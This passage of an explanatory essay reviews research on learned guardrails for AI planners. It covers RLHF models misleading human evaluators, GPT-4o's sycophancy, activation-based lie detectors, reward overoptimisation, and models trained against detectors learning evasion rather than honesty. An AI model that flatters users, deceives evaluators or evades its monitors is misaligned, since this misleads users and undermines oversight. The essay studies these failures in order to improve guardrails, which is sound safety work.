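| Story questions | Model of people's general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests for each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

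The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds compared with 540. But these programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the story questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, and people more often accepted wrong answers with complete confidence. A guardrail that relied only on high-confidence labels would therefore have kept some of the worst labels.

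These were small models from 2023, and later work has cast doubt on how they were trained. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the story questions never received the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct. The language model received only the first few hundred words of the story, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. In their own run of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

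Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, it learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information.

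The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It does not undo the finding that real evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers, since Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also retested only one of the three settings, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short too. Together, the two results suggest that the danger is greatest when whoever gives the reward can't check the facts, and the 72 per cent shows how much checking can improve the outcome.

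### Thumbs up for agreement

People may also give a high rating to something that is bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

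One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a user plans to spend his savings on a bad business idea. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a fifth of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If it has half the weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even though each reply's scores on the two signals are the same as before.

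The checks before the release missed the problem because some of them relied on the same kind of approval. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The standard tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

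This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. The case is still a problem for LeCun's suggestion that a machine should find human praise rewarding, since a thumbs-up is a small piece of praise. The clear-harm reply doesn't help much either. Few people would call a single flattering answer clearly harmful, and the damage comes from many such answers over weeks or months.

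However, OpenAI recognised the problem within two days, began to restore the old version on 28 April and then added tests for sycophancy. LeCun relies on this sort of trial and error. It worked quickly because the flattery was obvious to people viewing the conversations from outside.

### Why deception is the hardest case to label

A labeller who is deceived by a statement will label it honest, so the statements labelled deceptive are the ones that labellers saw through. The deceptions that fool people, which are the examples a guardrail most needs, are therefore either missing from the training data or mislabelled.

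Suppose a machine makes 1,000 statements, of which 100 are deceptive, and the labellers notice 60 of these. The training set contains 60 clumsy lies labelled as deceptive and 40 convincing ones labelled as honest. A guardrail that reproduced the labels perfectly would let all 40 convincing lies through. It would also score 100 per cent on a test set labelled in the same way, so the designers would have no sign that anything was wrong.

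Physical injuries are easier to label than deception because they leave evidence. A rater who misses a broken wrist on video can correct the label after an X-ray. Some deceptions also come to light, as when a car's brakes fail a week after the sale, and designers could wait before labelling or investigate a random sample. But a rater who never learns about a hidden fault never corrects the label. For deception, the clear-harm reply therefore covers only lies that are obvious to the rater, which are the ones people need least help with.

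Researchers can get around this by telling a model to lie, or training it to, so that they know which statements are lies without having to spot them. They can then look for something that distinguishes the lies from the honest statements and use it to label new cases.

### Lie detectors that read activations

Many of these detectors use a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Such a detector is usually a probe, a weighted sum of the activations, like the one that could read distances from a latent state. Researchers record the activations while the model gives honest and deceptive answers, average them over each answer, and fit the weights so that deceptive answers get high scores and honest ones get low scores. The examples are often pairs in which the model produces the same statement, once when told to be honest and once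 when told to deceive.

The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports values of at least 0.998 on clean data. The AUROC fell sharply when the style of the text changed, but adding varied styles to the training data brought the average back to about 0.98, even for styles not in that data. *Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results: a probe built on one family of models, Qwen, also detected deception in two others, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and the signal carried over between languages.

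Other results are much worse. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In its hardest part, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although researchers have shown that they do know it. On these lies, the benchmark's standard probe has an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama-3.3-70B, so when a lie is compared with an honest answer, the honest answer gets the higher lie score 88 per cent of the time.

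Wording explains much of the difficulty. Of the 139 lies Llama told in this part, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flagged every denial would reach an AUROC of 0.916 without any information from inside the model. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest answers that used exactly the same words, "I do not know the answer." On Llama, the detectors they had built from deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random weights.

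They also built a detector for whether a model knows the answer to a question. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denial of knowing the answer after each. Since the wording was identical, the detector had to use some other difference, ideally whether the model knew the answer. It separated lies from honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. This is a promising way to get labels without asking anyone to spot a lie, although the two sets of questions also differed in topic and form.

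A detector with a good AUROC may still not be good enough to label rare events. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, allowing false alarms on 1 per cent of honest answers. The best result on any model was 47 per cent of lies caught. If 100 statements out of 100,000 are lies, a detector this good would flag 47 of them along with about 1,000 honest statements. If a guardrail were trained on those flags, about 95 per cent of the statements labelled as lies would be honest.

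Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. A seller can mislead a buyer by saying truthfully that nobody has ever complained about a car's brakes. And if designers use a detector to train the model or guide its plans, the model may learn to evade it.

### What does a model believe?

All these accuracy figures depend on correctly labelled test cases. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used GPT-4o to label each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, so the probe's labels came from another learned model. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) warns that earlier benchmarks often treated a model's ignorance as deception.

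This may explain why a probing method failed in a study by Wen and colleagues. The method detects bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained with RLHF. They concluded that deception which arises naturally may differ inside the model from deception that researchers build in. But the RLHF model may not have represented its programs as wrong internally, in which case there was no deception for the probe to detect.

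In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a detector properly. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label a case, someone has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and its words may not reveal either.

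A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, for example, may have learned a reflex without trying to make Alice believe anything. In another common test, the model must play a secret agent whose facility may have had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story, and an author who makes a character lie is not deceiving the reader.

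A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept saying so under most questioning. They think it may have adopted the belief, which would make its statement sincere. In the secret-agent type of test, by contrast, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again when they told it to stop role-playing. A researcher who labelled both claims as lies would be training a detector partly on statements that may be sincere.

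Liars' Bench defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. That gives every statement a label, but it assumes that the belief stays the same under pressure, and the Qwen example suggests that it may not. Training a model to lie doesn't establish what it believes either. Al Zami and colleagues cite 2026 research that found that models trained this way often don't hold the belief they deny.

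Researchers can also label deception by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Smith and colleagues accept these labels as sound for current models when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. But this method would label deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't state that intention, and a detector trained on such labels might learn to recognise only deception that the model states in its reasoning. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet check whether today's detectors will fail on more serious deception. They exclude sycophancy from the problem because researchers can measure it from behaviour without knowing what the model believes.

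Part of Smith and colleagues' argument applies less strongly to LeCun's planner. They explain that beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so an observer who knows two of them can often work out the third. For example, a hungry dog that ignores its bowl probably thinks the bowl is empty. Researchers can see only a language model's actions, but with LeCun's planner they could also inspect its explicit objectives and separate world model.

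Engineers could then ask listeners what they believed after hearing a statement, instead of asking labellers whether it was deceptive. They could compare the answers with the facts and train the world model to predict such beliefs. A mechanic can supply the facts for a claim about a car's brakes, but the engineers would have nothing to compare the answers with if nobody can check the claim, as with a machine's forecast of what its own plan will do in ten years.

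## What happens when a planner searches against a learned guardrail?

Better labels reduce a guardrail's errors but don't eliminate them. The remaining errors may look harmless when the guardrail is tested on situations that someone else has chosen. But a planner searches for situations itself, and it may settle on one that the guardrail wrongly accepts.

### One million candidate plans

Suppose a guardrail recognises 99.9 per cent of the harmful plans in a test. A planner then considers one million plans, of which 1 per cent are harmful. The guardrail rejects 9,990 of the 10,000 harmful plans and accepts the other ten. For simplicity, it also accepts all 990,000 safe plans.

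The planner chooses the accepted plan with the best task score. Harmful plans are often shortcuts, like the warehouse robot's route close past the worker, so one of the ten harmful plans that the guardrail accepted may well have the best score. The planner would then choose it, even though the guardrail correctly rejected the other 9,990. If the planner chose at random among the accepted plans, it would choose a harmful one only about once in 99,000 times.

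The longer a planner searches, the more likely it is to find a harmful plan that the guardrail misses. Among 1,000 plans, ten would be harmful, and there would be only a 1 per cent chance that the guardrail missed any of them. Among a million, it would almost certainly miss some. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice, a guardrail that misses one plan will probably miss similar ones too, so it might miss none in most searches and hundreds in a few.

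Test accuracy is an average over the test cases, but the guardrail has to be right about the one plan the planner selects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that is small on tested examples from one that is small for every available course of action. The second kind would limit how bad the planner's choice could be. If every plan's predicted cost were within 1 of its true cost, the chosen plan could be at most 2 worse than the best plan, since its predicted cost might be 1 too low and the best plan's 1 too high. But testing a sample of plans can't establish such a limit for the plans outside the sample.

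### Following the gradient towards an error

A planner that samples plans at random finds the guardrail's errors only by chance. LeCun's planner can instead follow the gradient, changing a plan in small steps that lower its cost. If the guardrail is one of the costs, some of these changes will make the plan safer, while others will only make the guardrail underestimate the harm, and the gradient does not indicate which are which.

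A planner's search can make small errors in a learned guardrail add up. Suppose the guardrail computes a weighted sum of 10,000 numbers in the latent state, and each weight is wrong by 0.01 in one direction or the other. If each number changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the resulting errors cancel, and the score is typically wrong by about 0.01. If the planner changes each number in the direction that makes all the errors add up, the score is wrong by 1, a hundred times as much.

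An adversarial example is an input that optimisation has pushed into such an error. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, show a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. They suggest that planning with a world model is a similar search, in which the planner changes actions instead of an image and aims for a goal instead of the label "tabby cat".

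A hard constraint removes some of this pressure, because the planner gains nothing by lowering the guardrail's score once a plan is within the limit. With a penalty, it gains from every further reduction in the score, whether or not the plan becomes less harmful. But even under a constraint, the planner gains from any error that brings a harmful plan within the limit if that plan serves its objective better, so the million-plans problem remains.

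### Two chances to generalise badly

Byrnes argues that the design he reconstructed from LeCun's paper would have to generalise correctly twice. First, the frozen network that scores human joy and pain must generalise from the video frames people rated to everything the machine perceives later. Then the critic must generalise from the intrinsic costs it has recorded to the plans and situations the machine considers next. In both cases, the new inputs may be very different from the training data, and the machine's own search would tend to find the mistakes.

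His example of the first problem is a machine that gets a good score from watching films of happy people, because the films trigger the network by mistake. The machine starts making its own films and finds that certain visual textures raise the score much further, although nobody is any happier. His example of the second is a machine that can invent new technology, so it can consider actions that would change the world more than anything it has experienced. If the critic wrongly predicts a very low cost for one strange plan, the search will favour that plan.

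Byrnes calls the machine the adversary in both cases, but it can play that role without wanting to defeat its guardrail, just by continuing to search for a lower cost. The critic also inherits the score's errors and adds its own.

LeCun's design could avoid the second problem for short plans. In his 2023 diagram, the guardrails apply directly to every predicted state, so the planner needs the critic only for events after its simulation ends. But a longer simulation depends more on the world model, which must also generalise. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically, and that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a system is safe.

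Byrnes's examples are thought experiments about future machines far more capable than any that use LeCun's architecture today. But researchers have tested part of the mechanism on small world models that plan the way LeCun describes.

### Planners that exploit their world models

One of these tests comes from LeCun and his colleagues. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared how close a plan came to its goal in the world model's prediction with how close it came in a simulator. On 50 maze problems, a gradient-based planner steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the distance in the simulator, because it had found actions that worked only in the model.

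Agrawal and colleagues also tested the cross-entropy method, which does not use gradients. It samples hundreds of action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around them and repeats. In the maze, this planner showed practically no gap between prediction and reality, so they concluded that it appeared more robust to errors in the model.

Tian and colleagues found that this robustness depends on the task. They ran the same kind of planner for 30 rounds and carried out its current plan after every round. In one task, a dot had to pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The plan solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, but only 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though its predicted cost kept falling. The plan at round 30 failed on 52 per cent of the problems that the planner had solved in at least one round. In one case, the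 model predicted that the final plan would take the dot to the goal, but the dot ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the planner lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems it had solved, and in the other six it lost at most 8 per cent. One of those six used the same maze and world model as Agrawal and colleagues. There the planner solved all 50 problems and lost none, so the two studies agree on that setup.

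The failures in the wall task came from a mistake in the training data. The dot moved two units for each unit of action in the images but only one unit in the recorded positions, so the model predicted half the distance an action would really move the dot. As a result, the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because that data contained the same mistake. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model with corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82 per cent and the planner lost only 5 per cent of the problems it had solved.

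This supports LeCun's confidence in trial and error, since engineers found the cause and fixed it. But they could run every plan in a simulator and see which ones failed, which is not an option when failure means an injury. The experiments measured distance to a goal rather than harm, but a guardrail would receive the same predicted states. If the model wrongly predicted that a robot arm would stop short of a person, even a perfect harm classifier would accept the plan.

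### How much optimisation can a learned score take?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar effect in chatbots. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and checked the results with the large one, which served as the true reward.

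In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence measures how far this selection moves the chatbot's answers from those it would normally give. It is zero when n is 1 and otherwise equals

log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward follows the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where α measures how quickly the reward rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. At that point the chosen answers are no better than the ones the chatbot began with, although the small model scores them more highly than ever.

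A search of one million answers has a d of about 3.6. With these values of α and β, the true reward is 2.3 and still rising. With a less reliable reward model (β = 0.2), the true reward would peak at 1.25 after about 1,400 answers and fall to about 1.0 after a million. The amount of search that helps therefore depends on the quality of the learned score. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n only up to 60,000 answers, where d is about 3.2, so the formula's predictions for much larger searches are extrapolations.

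For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d), in which the reward falls more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model also over-optimise, and that the same formula describes them.

More recent work has clarified how much additional labels help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the improvement over the starting policy is at most

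σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If σ and p are both 1, 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 and a million allow at most 5.4, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38 per cent. With 1,000 comparisons, letting K exceed about 7.6 does not raise the limit further and risks over-optimisation.

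The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. Real reward models can generalise, but when Aouad and colleagues trained them on up to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a larger model, the formula still explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

These laws apply most directly to a learned score that a system tries to maximise. A guardrail only has to exclude plans, so it does not need to rank the best ones correctly. But if LeCun's planner adds the guardrail's score to its task cost, as in his 2022 equations, it will try to minimise that score too.

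### When a penalty on drift does not help

Developers often limit over-optimisation with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to how far the model's behaviour has diverged from its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases.

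Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t is 1/t². A policy could give such an answer with probability 1/t and otherwise behave normally, which adds at least 1 to its average score for any t. The KL divergence is about 0.04 when t is 100 and about 0.0008 when t is 10,000, so as t increases, the policy can keep its gain while the penalty almost disappears. If the probability falls a little more slowly than the error grows, the gain can even grow without limit. Nearly all of the policy's answers are the same as before, so people are no better off.

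The same strategy fails if the errors follow a normal distribution. An error of 100 standard deviations is then so unlikely that giving such an answer 1 per cent of the time produces a KL divergence of about 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed errors, results keep improving as the penalty weakens, provided that the errors are independent of true quality and that quality has no upper limit. They doubt that real errors are independent.

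Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random text and chatbot answers, and by searching for text with unusually high scores. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed. The researchers note that designers can also rule out this kind of failure by using a reward with an upper limit. A classifier's probability of injury gives guardrails such a limit because it can't go below zero, so a planner can gain only a limited amount by making the classifier wrong. But a bounded score does not limit the actual harm, and a harmful plan can still pass if the classifier gives it a probability of zero.

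### Training with a lie detector

Using a detector to catch deception during training may make an AI system more honest or better at avoiding the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when each happens. They built a collection of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one question, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the background information includes a record of the app recommending unsuitable content to children. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the background information.

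The researchers used 5 per cent of the examples to train a probe to detect lies from the activations of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The probe then helped simulated labellers choose between the answers in the remaining examples. The labellers valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie the probe caught at −1 and a lie it missed at 2, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time. This imitates people who like a pleasing falsehood unless somebody warns them.

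Cundy and Gleave trained language models on these choices using two methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the language model writes its own answers for a reward model to score, so it can discover new ways of getting a high score. In DPO, it learns only from the pairs already in the collection. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
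|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers rose sharply to more than 85 per cent once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 per cent of lies. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25 per cent for realistic detectors. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty on drift brought GRPO's deception rate close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers.

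The probe could catch 99.8 per cent of lies, but only by also flagging about a quarter of the truthful answers. However, many of the lies from the model in the table's first row scored just below the alarm threshold and well above the truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them.

The experiment used one collection of questions, simulated labellers and models that their developers had already trained to be honest, so its results are better evidence about which conditions matter than about exact thresholds. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies, training the model on fixed examples, keeping it close to a trusted model and holding back a second detector to check for evasion.

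LeCun's planner would meet some of these conditions less easily than a chatbot. It explores by design, as GRPO does, and would check every plan against its guardrail, whereas the lie detector affected only the labels. In another test, Cundy and Gleave found that giving GRPO a more accurate model of the rewards generally increased deception. A better planner might likewise be better at finding lies its guardrail misses.

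### What the countermeasures cost

Designers could train several guardrails and reject a plan if any of them flags it. If two guardrails each missed 0.1 per cent of harmful plans and their errors were independent, both would miss the same plan one time in a million. In the earlier example of 10,000 harmful plans, the average number missed would fall from ten to 0.01. But models trained on the same data often share errors, as they did in the slippery-road experiment. Extra models also take more time to train and run, and each one adds false alarms.

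Tian and colleagues compared an ensemble with several other remedies. The table gives the percentage of problems the final plan solved in each of three tasks. The wall and two-room tasks involve moving through a door, and the cube task involves moving a cube with a robot arm.

| Planner | Wall | Cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| Actions kept within the range of the training data | 52 | 61 | 70 |
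| Search stopped early | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| Penalty when five models disagree | 61 | not tested | not tested |
| Check that actions match predictions | 76 | 79 | 81 |

The last remedy uses a small network to infer which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This adds at most about 3 per cent to the planning time, but it can make a sound planner worse. In one task where the planner had lost few problems, the check reduced its success rate from 67 to 52 per cent. The check also tests only the world model, so it would not catch a guardrail that labels a correctly predicted injury as safe.

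**Pessimistic estimates.** A filter can be built to judge an action by the worst state close to the predicted one, as Cao and Bansal do. They limit the radius of this search, because a larger one may include states that could not physically occur and make the filter needlessly cautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that when the world model represents safe and harmful situations in the same way, a pessimistic filter can refuse the unsafe actions only by refusing the safe ones too. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one with a separate encoder for safety refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

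Stopping the search early raised the success rate in the wall task from 39 to 56 per cent, but the best stopping point depends on the task. Tian and colleagues chose it by carrying out plans for a separate set of problems, so designers would need a safe way to find out what a plan does. A penalty on drift from the starting policy may have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the true reward at a given distance from that policy.

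*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for such limits. It studies systems that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes, whether written by hand or learned. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing great harm takes skill. For example, a coding agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a change accepted into the software that runs a power grid.

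Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting a system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. They assume that maximising an arbitrary objective would usually leave the world much worse than it is now, which is plausible for a machine that can rearrange the world but much less so for a warehouse robot. The limit also prevents the machine from finding the unusual solutions for which people might want a powerful planner.

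A filter can keep a planner near known data by treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* reports that this prevented both familiar and new kinds of failure in tests, though without a formal guarantee. However, such a filter also rejects safe plans that are new, and it can miss bad plans whose predictions look familiar. In the wall task, Tian and colleagues found that all but one of the failed plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image would be. A standard measure of unfamiliarity was no better than chance at distinguishing these plans from successful ones.

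In adversarial training, engineers search for a model's mistakes and train on them. Agrawal and colleagues slightly altered the states and actions in their training data in whatever direction most increased the world model's error, then trained the model to still predict the original outcome. This raised a gradient-based planner's success rate from 68 to 98 per cent in the maze and from 80 to 96 per cent in their version of the wall task. The planner then matched, nearly matched or beat the cross-entropy method in every simulated task, and planned about ten times as fast.

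They also ran the planner, recorded what its plans really did and retrained the model on the results, which is close to LeCun's trial and error. This raised the success rate in the maze to 88 per cent but made no difference in the other two tasks, so adding data from the planner's failures was not enough by itself.

Adversarial training also has drawbacks. Agrawal and colleagues report that alterations make the model worse if they are too large, and they haven't yet shown that the method works on real robots. For a guardrail, the method would also rely on small changes leaving the harm unchanged. That is usually true of a change in lighting, but moving a knife by a centimetre can determine whether it cuts someone.

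**A hand-written limit behind the learned guardrail.** Designers can put a hand-written limit, such as a control barrier function, between the planner and the motors. Suppose seven of the ten harmful plans that the guardrail missed would hit someone too hard, and the other three would deceive someone. If the sensors are accurate, a limit on force stops all seven, no matter how well the planner searches. The planner can still choose one of the other three, because there is no such limit for deception. The force limit also makes the machine slower and makes it stop more often, as already happens with factory robots.

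## Do rules written in plain language avoid the problem?

Although nobody has a formula for deception, a designer can still write the rule "do not mislead the user". A trained language model can apply that rule to cases its author never considered, which gives designers an option between code and raw human feedback. LeCun's suggestion that a machine should obey humans unless this would hurt someone is a rule of this kind. Developers use written rules to label training data for a chatbot or to generate examples for a separate classifier, or they have a model read the rules each time it judges something.

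### A constitution that produces training labels

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, introduced the first method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The constitution was a short list of principles in ordinary English. In the first stage, a chatbot answered a question, criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. Engineers then trained the chatbot on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the chatbot wrote two answers to each question, and a language model judged which one fitted a principle better.

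In preference learning, Anthropic used these judgements instead of human ones to compare answers for harm, but it still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. The new document relies more on principles and the reasons for them. Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that Anthropic uses the document in training to create synthetic data and rank responses, and that the document keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

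This kind of training shapes how a chatbot tends to answer, but it does not by itself check each answer against the written rules. In this way, the chatbot resembles LeCun's policy module, which imitates earlier plans without using the cost module. Designers who wanted a guardrail could keep the reward model from the second stage and use it to score predicted outcomes.

### Classifiers trained on examples written to order

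Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used written rules to build a separate check on a chatbot in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The rules, called a constitution, list permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, they permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with acquiring controlled chemicals.

A language model with no training to refuse harmful requests wrote questions in all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers filtered out accidental refusals and varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them. They also collected harmless material from contractors, then trained one classifier to judge questions and another to judge answers.

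The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its loss is

L = λL_text + Σ L_label(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. L_label is the usual logarithmic loss for yes-or-no labels, L_text is the loss for predicting the next token, and λ is a weight. Training pushes every pₜ towards the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to stop a harmful answer early.

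In automated tests, the guarded chatbot refused more than 95 per cent of new attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. It also refused an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7 per cent more computing. People who could earn up to $15,000 spent over 3,000 hours testing an earlier prototype, which refused far more often. None found a single method that drew even half-detailed answers to all ten test questions.

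*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. A simple probe on the chatbot's activations screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which judges the question and answer together. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations. Some of these may have been harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower.

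The successor uses a fortieth as much computing as a single-classifier version, which used about 50 per cent more than the older design. If the 2025 overhead is a fair starting point, the successor's would be roughly 1 per cent. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unguarded chatbot's. Experts had found such methods for a preceding version, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

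Outsiders took part in these tests, but Anthropic designed them and used language models to grade the answers. The results are still good evidence that a guardrail trained from written rules can withstand determined attempts to break it in a narrow subject. Chemical weapons suit the method because specialists can list the dangerous materials and procedures, whereas a list of misleading statements would be much harder to write.

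### Models that read the policy each time

Changing the constitution of such a classifier means generating new examples and training it again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that let developers change the rules without retraining, by editing a written policy. Each model takes the policy and a piece of text, reasons step by step about whether the text breaks the policy, and gives a verdict.

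OpenAI's main internal test gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2 per cent when reasoning. These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies, because errors add up across policies. For example, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five independent policies would be right on all five only 47 per cent of the time.

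On two public collections, the models had F1 scores of 79 to 83 per cent. F1 combines the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that catches 80 per cent of harmful items and is right in 80 per cent of its alarms scores 80 per cent, but so does one that catches 95 per cent and is right in only 69 per cent. Designers therefore can't tell from the score alone how much harm a model misses or how many of its alarms are false.

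In an outside test, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, used the smaller model to judge recorded steps by web agents. It classified 89.4 per cent of the steps correctly and wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of the safe ones. False alarms therefore account for at most 2.5 of the 10.6 percentage points of error, so most of its mistakes were unsafe steps that it failed to flag.

Checking content against a written policy takes time. OpenAI says that Safety Reasoner, its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard, and related checks have used up to 16 per cent of all computing in some recent launches. OpenAI often uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. It warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

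Newer models are faster. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports 93.7 per cent accuracy on 7,033 cases with an average delay of 58 milliseconds. When it controlled an agent's permissions, it worked faster than a language-model judge, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. *AdaGuard* (2026) accepts any numbered list of rules and identifies which ones a system has broken. Its mid-sized model was 89.3 per cent accurate on one collection and 71.8 per cent on another, DynaBench.

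### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

A guard can score well without using its policy if harmful cases sound harmful. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could separate the cases in DynaBench almost perfectly by only counting words, without seeing the policy. A good score on DynaBench is therefore poor evidence that a guard applies its policy.

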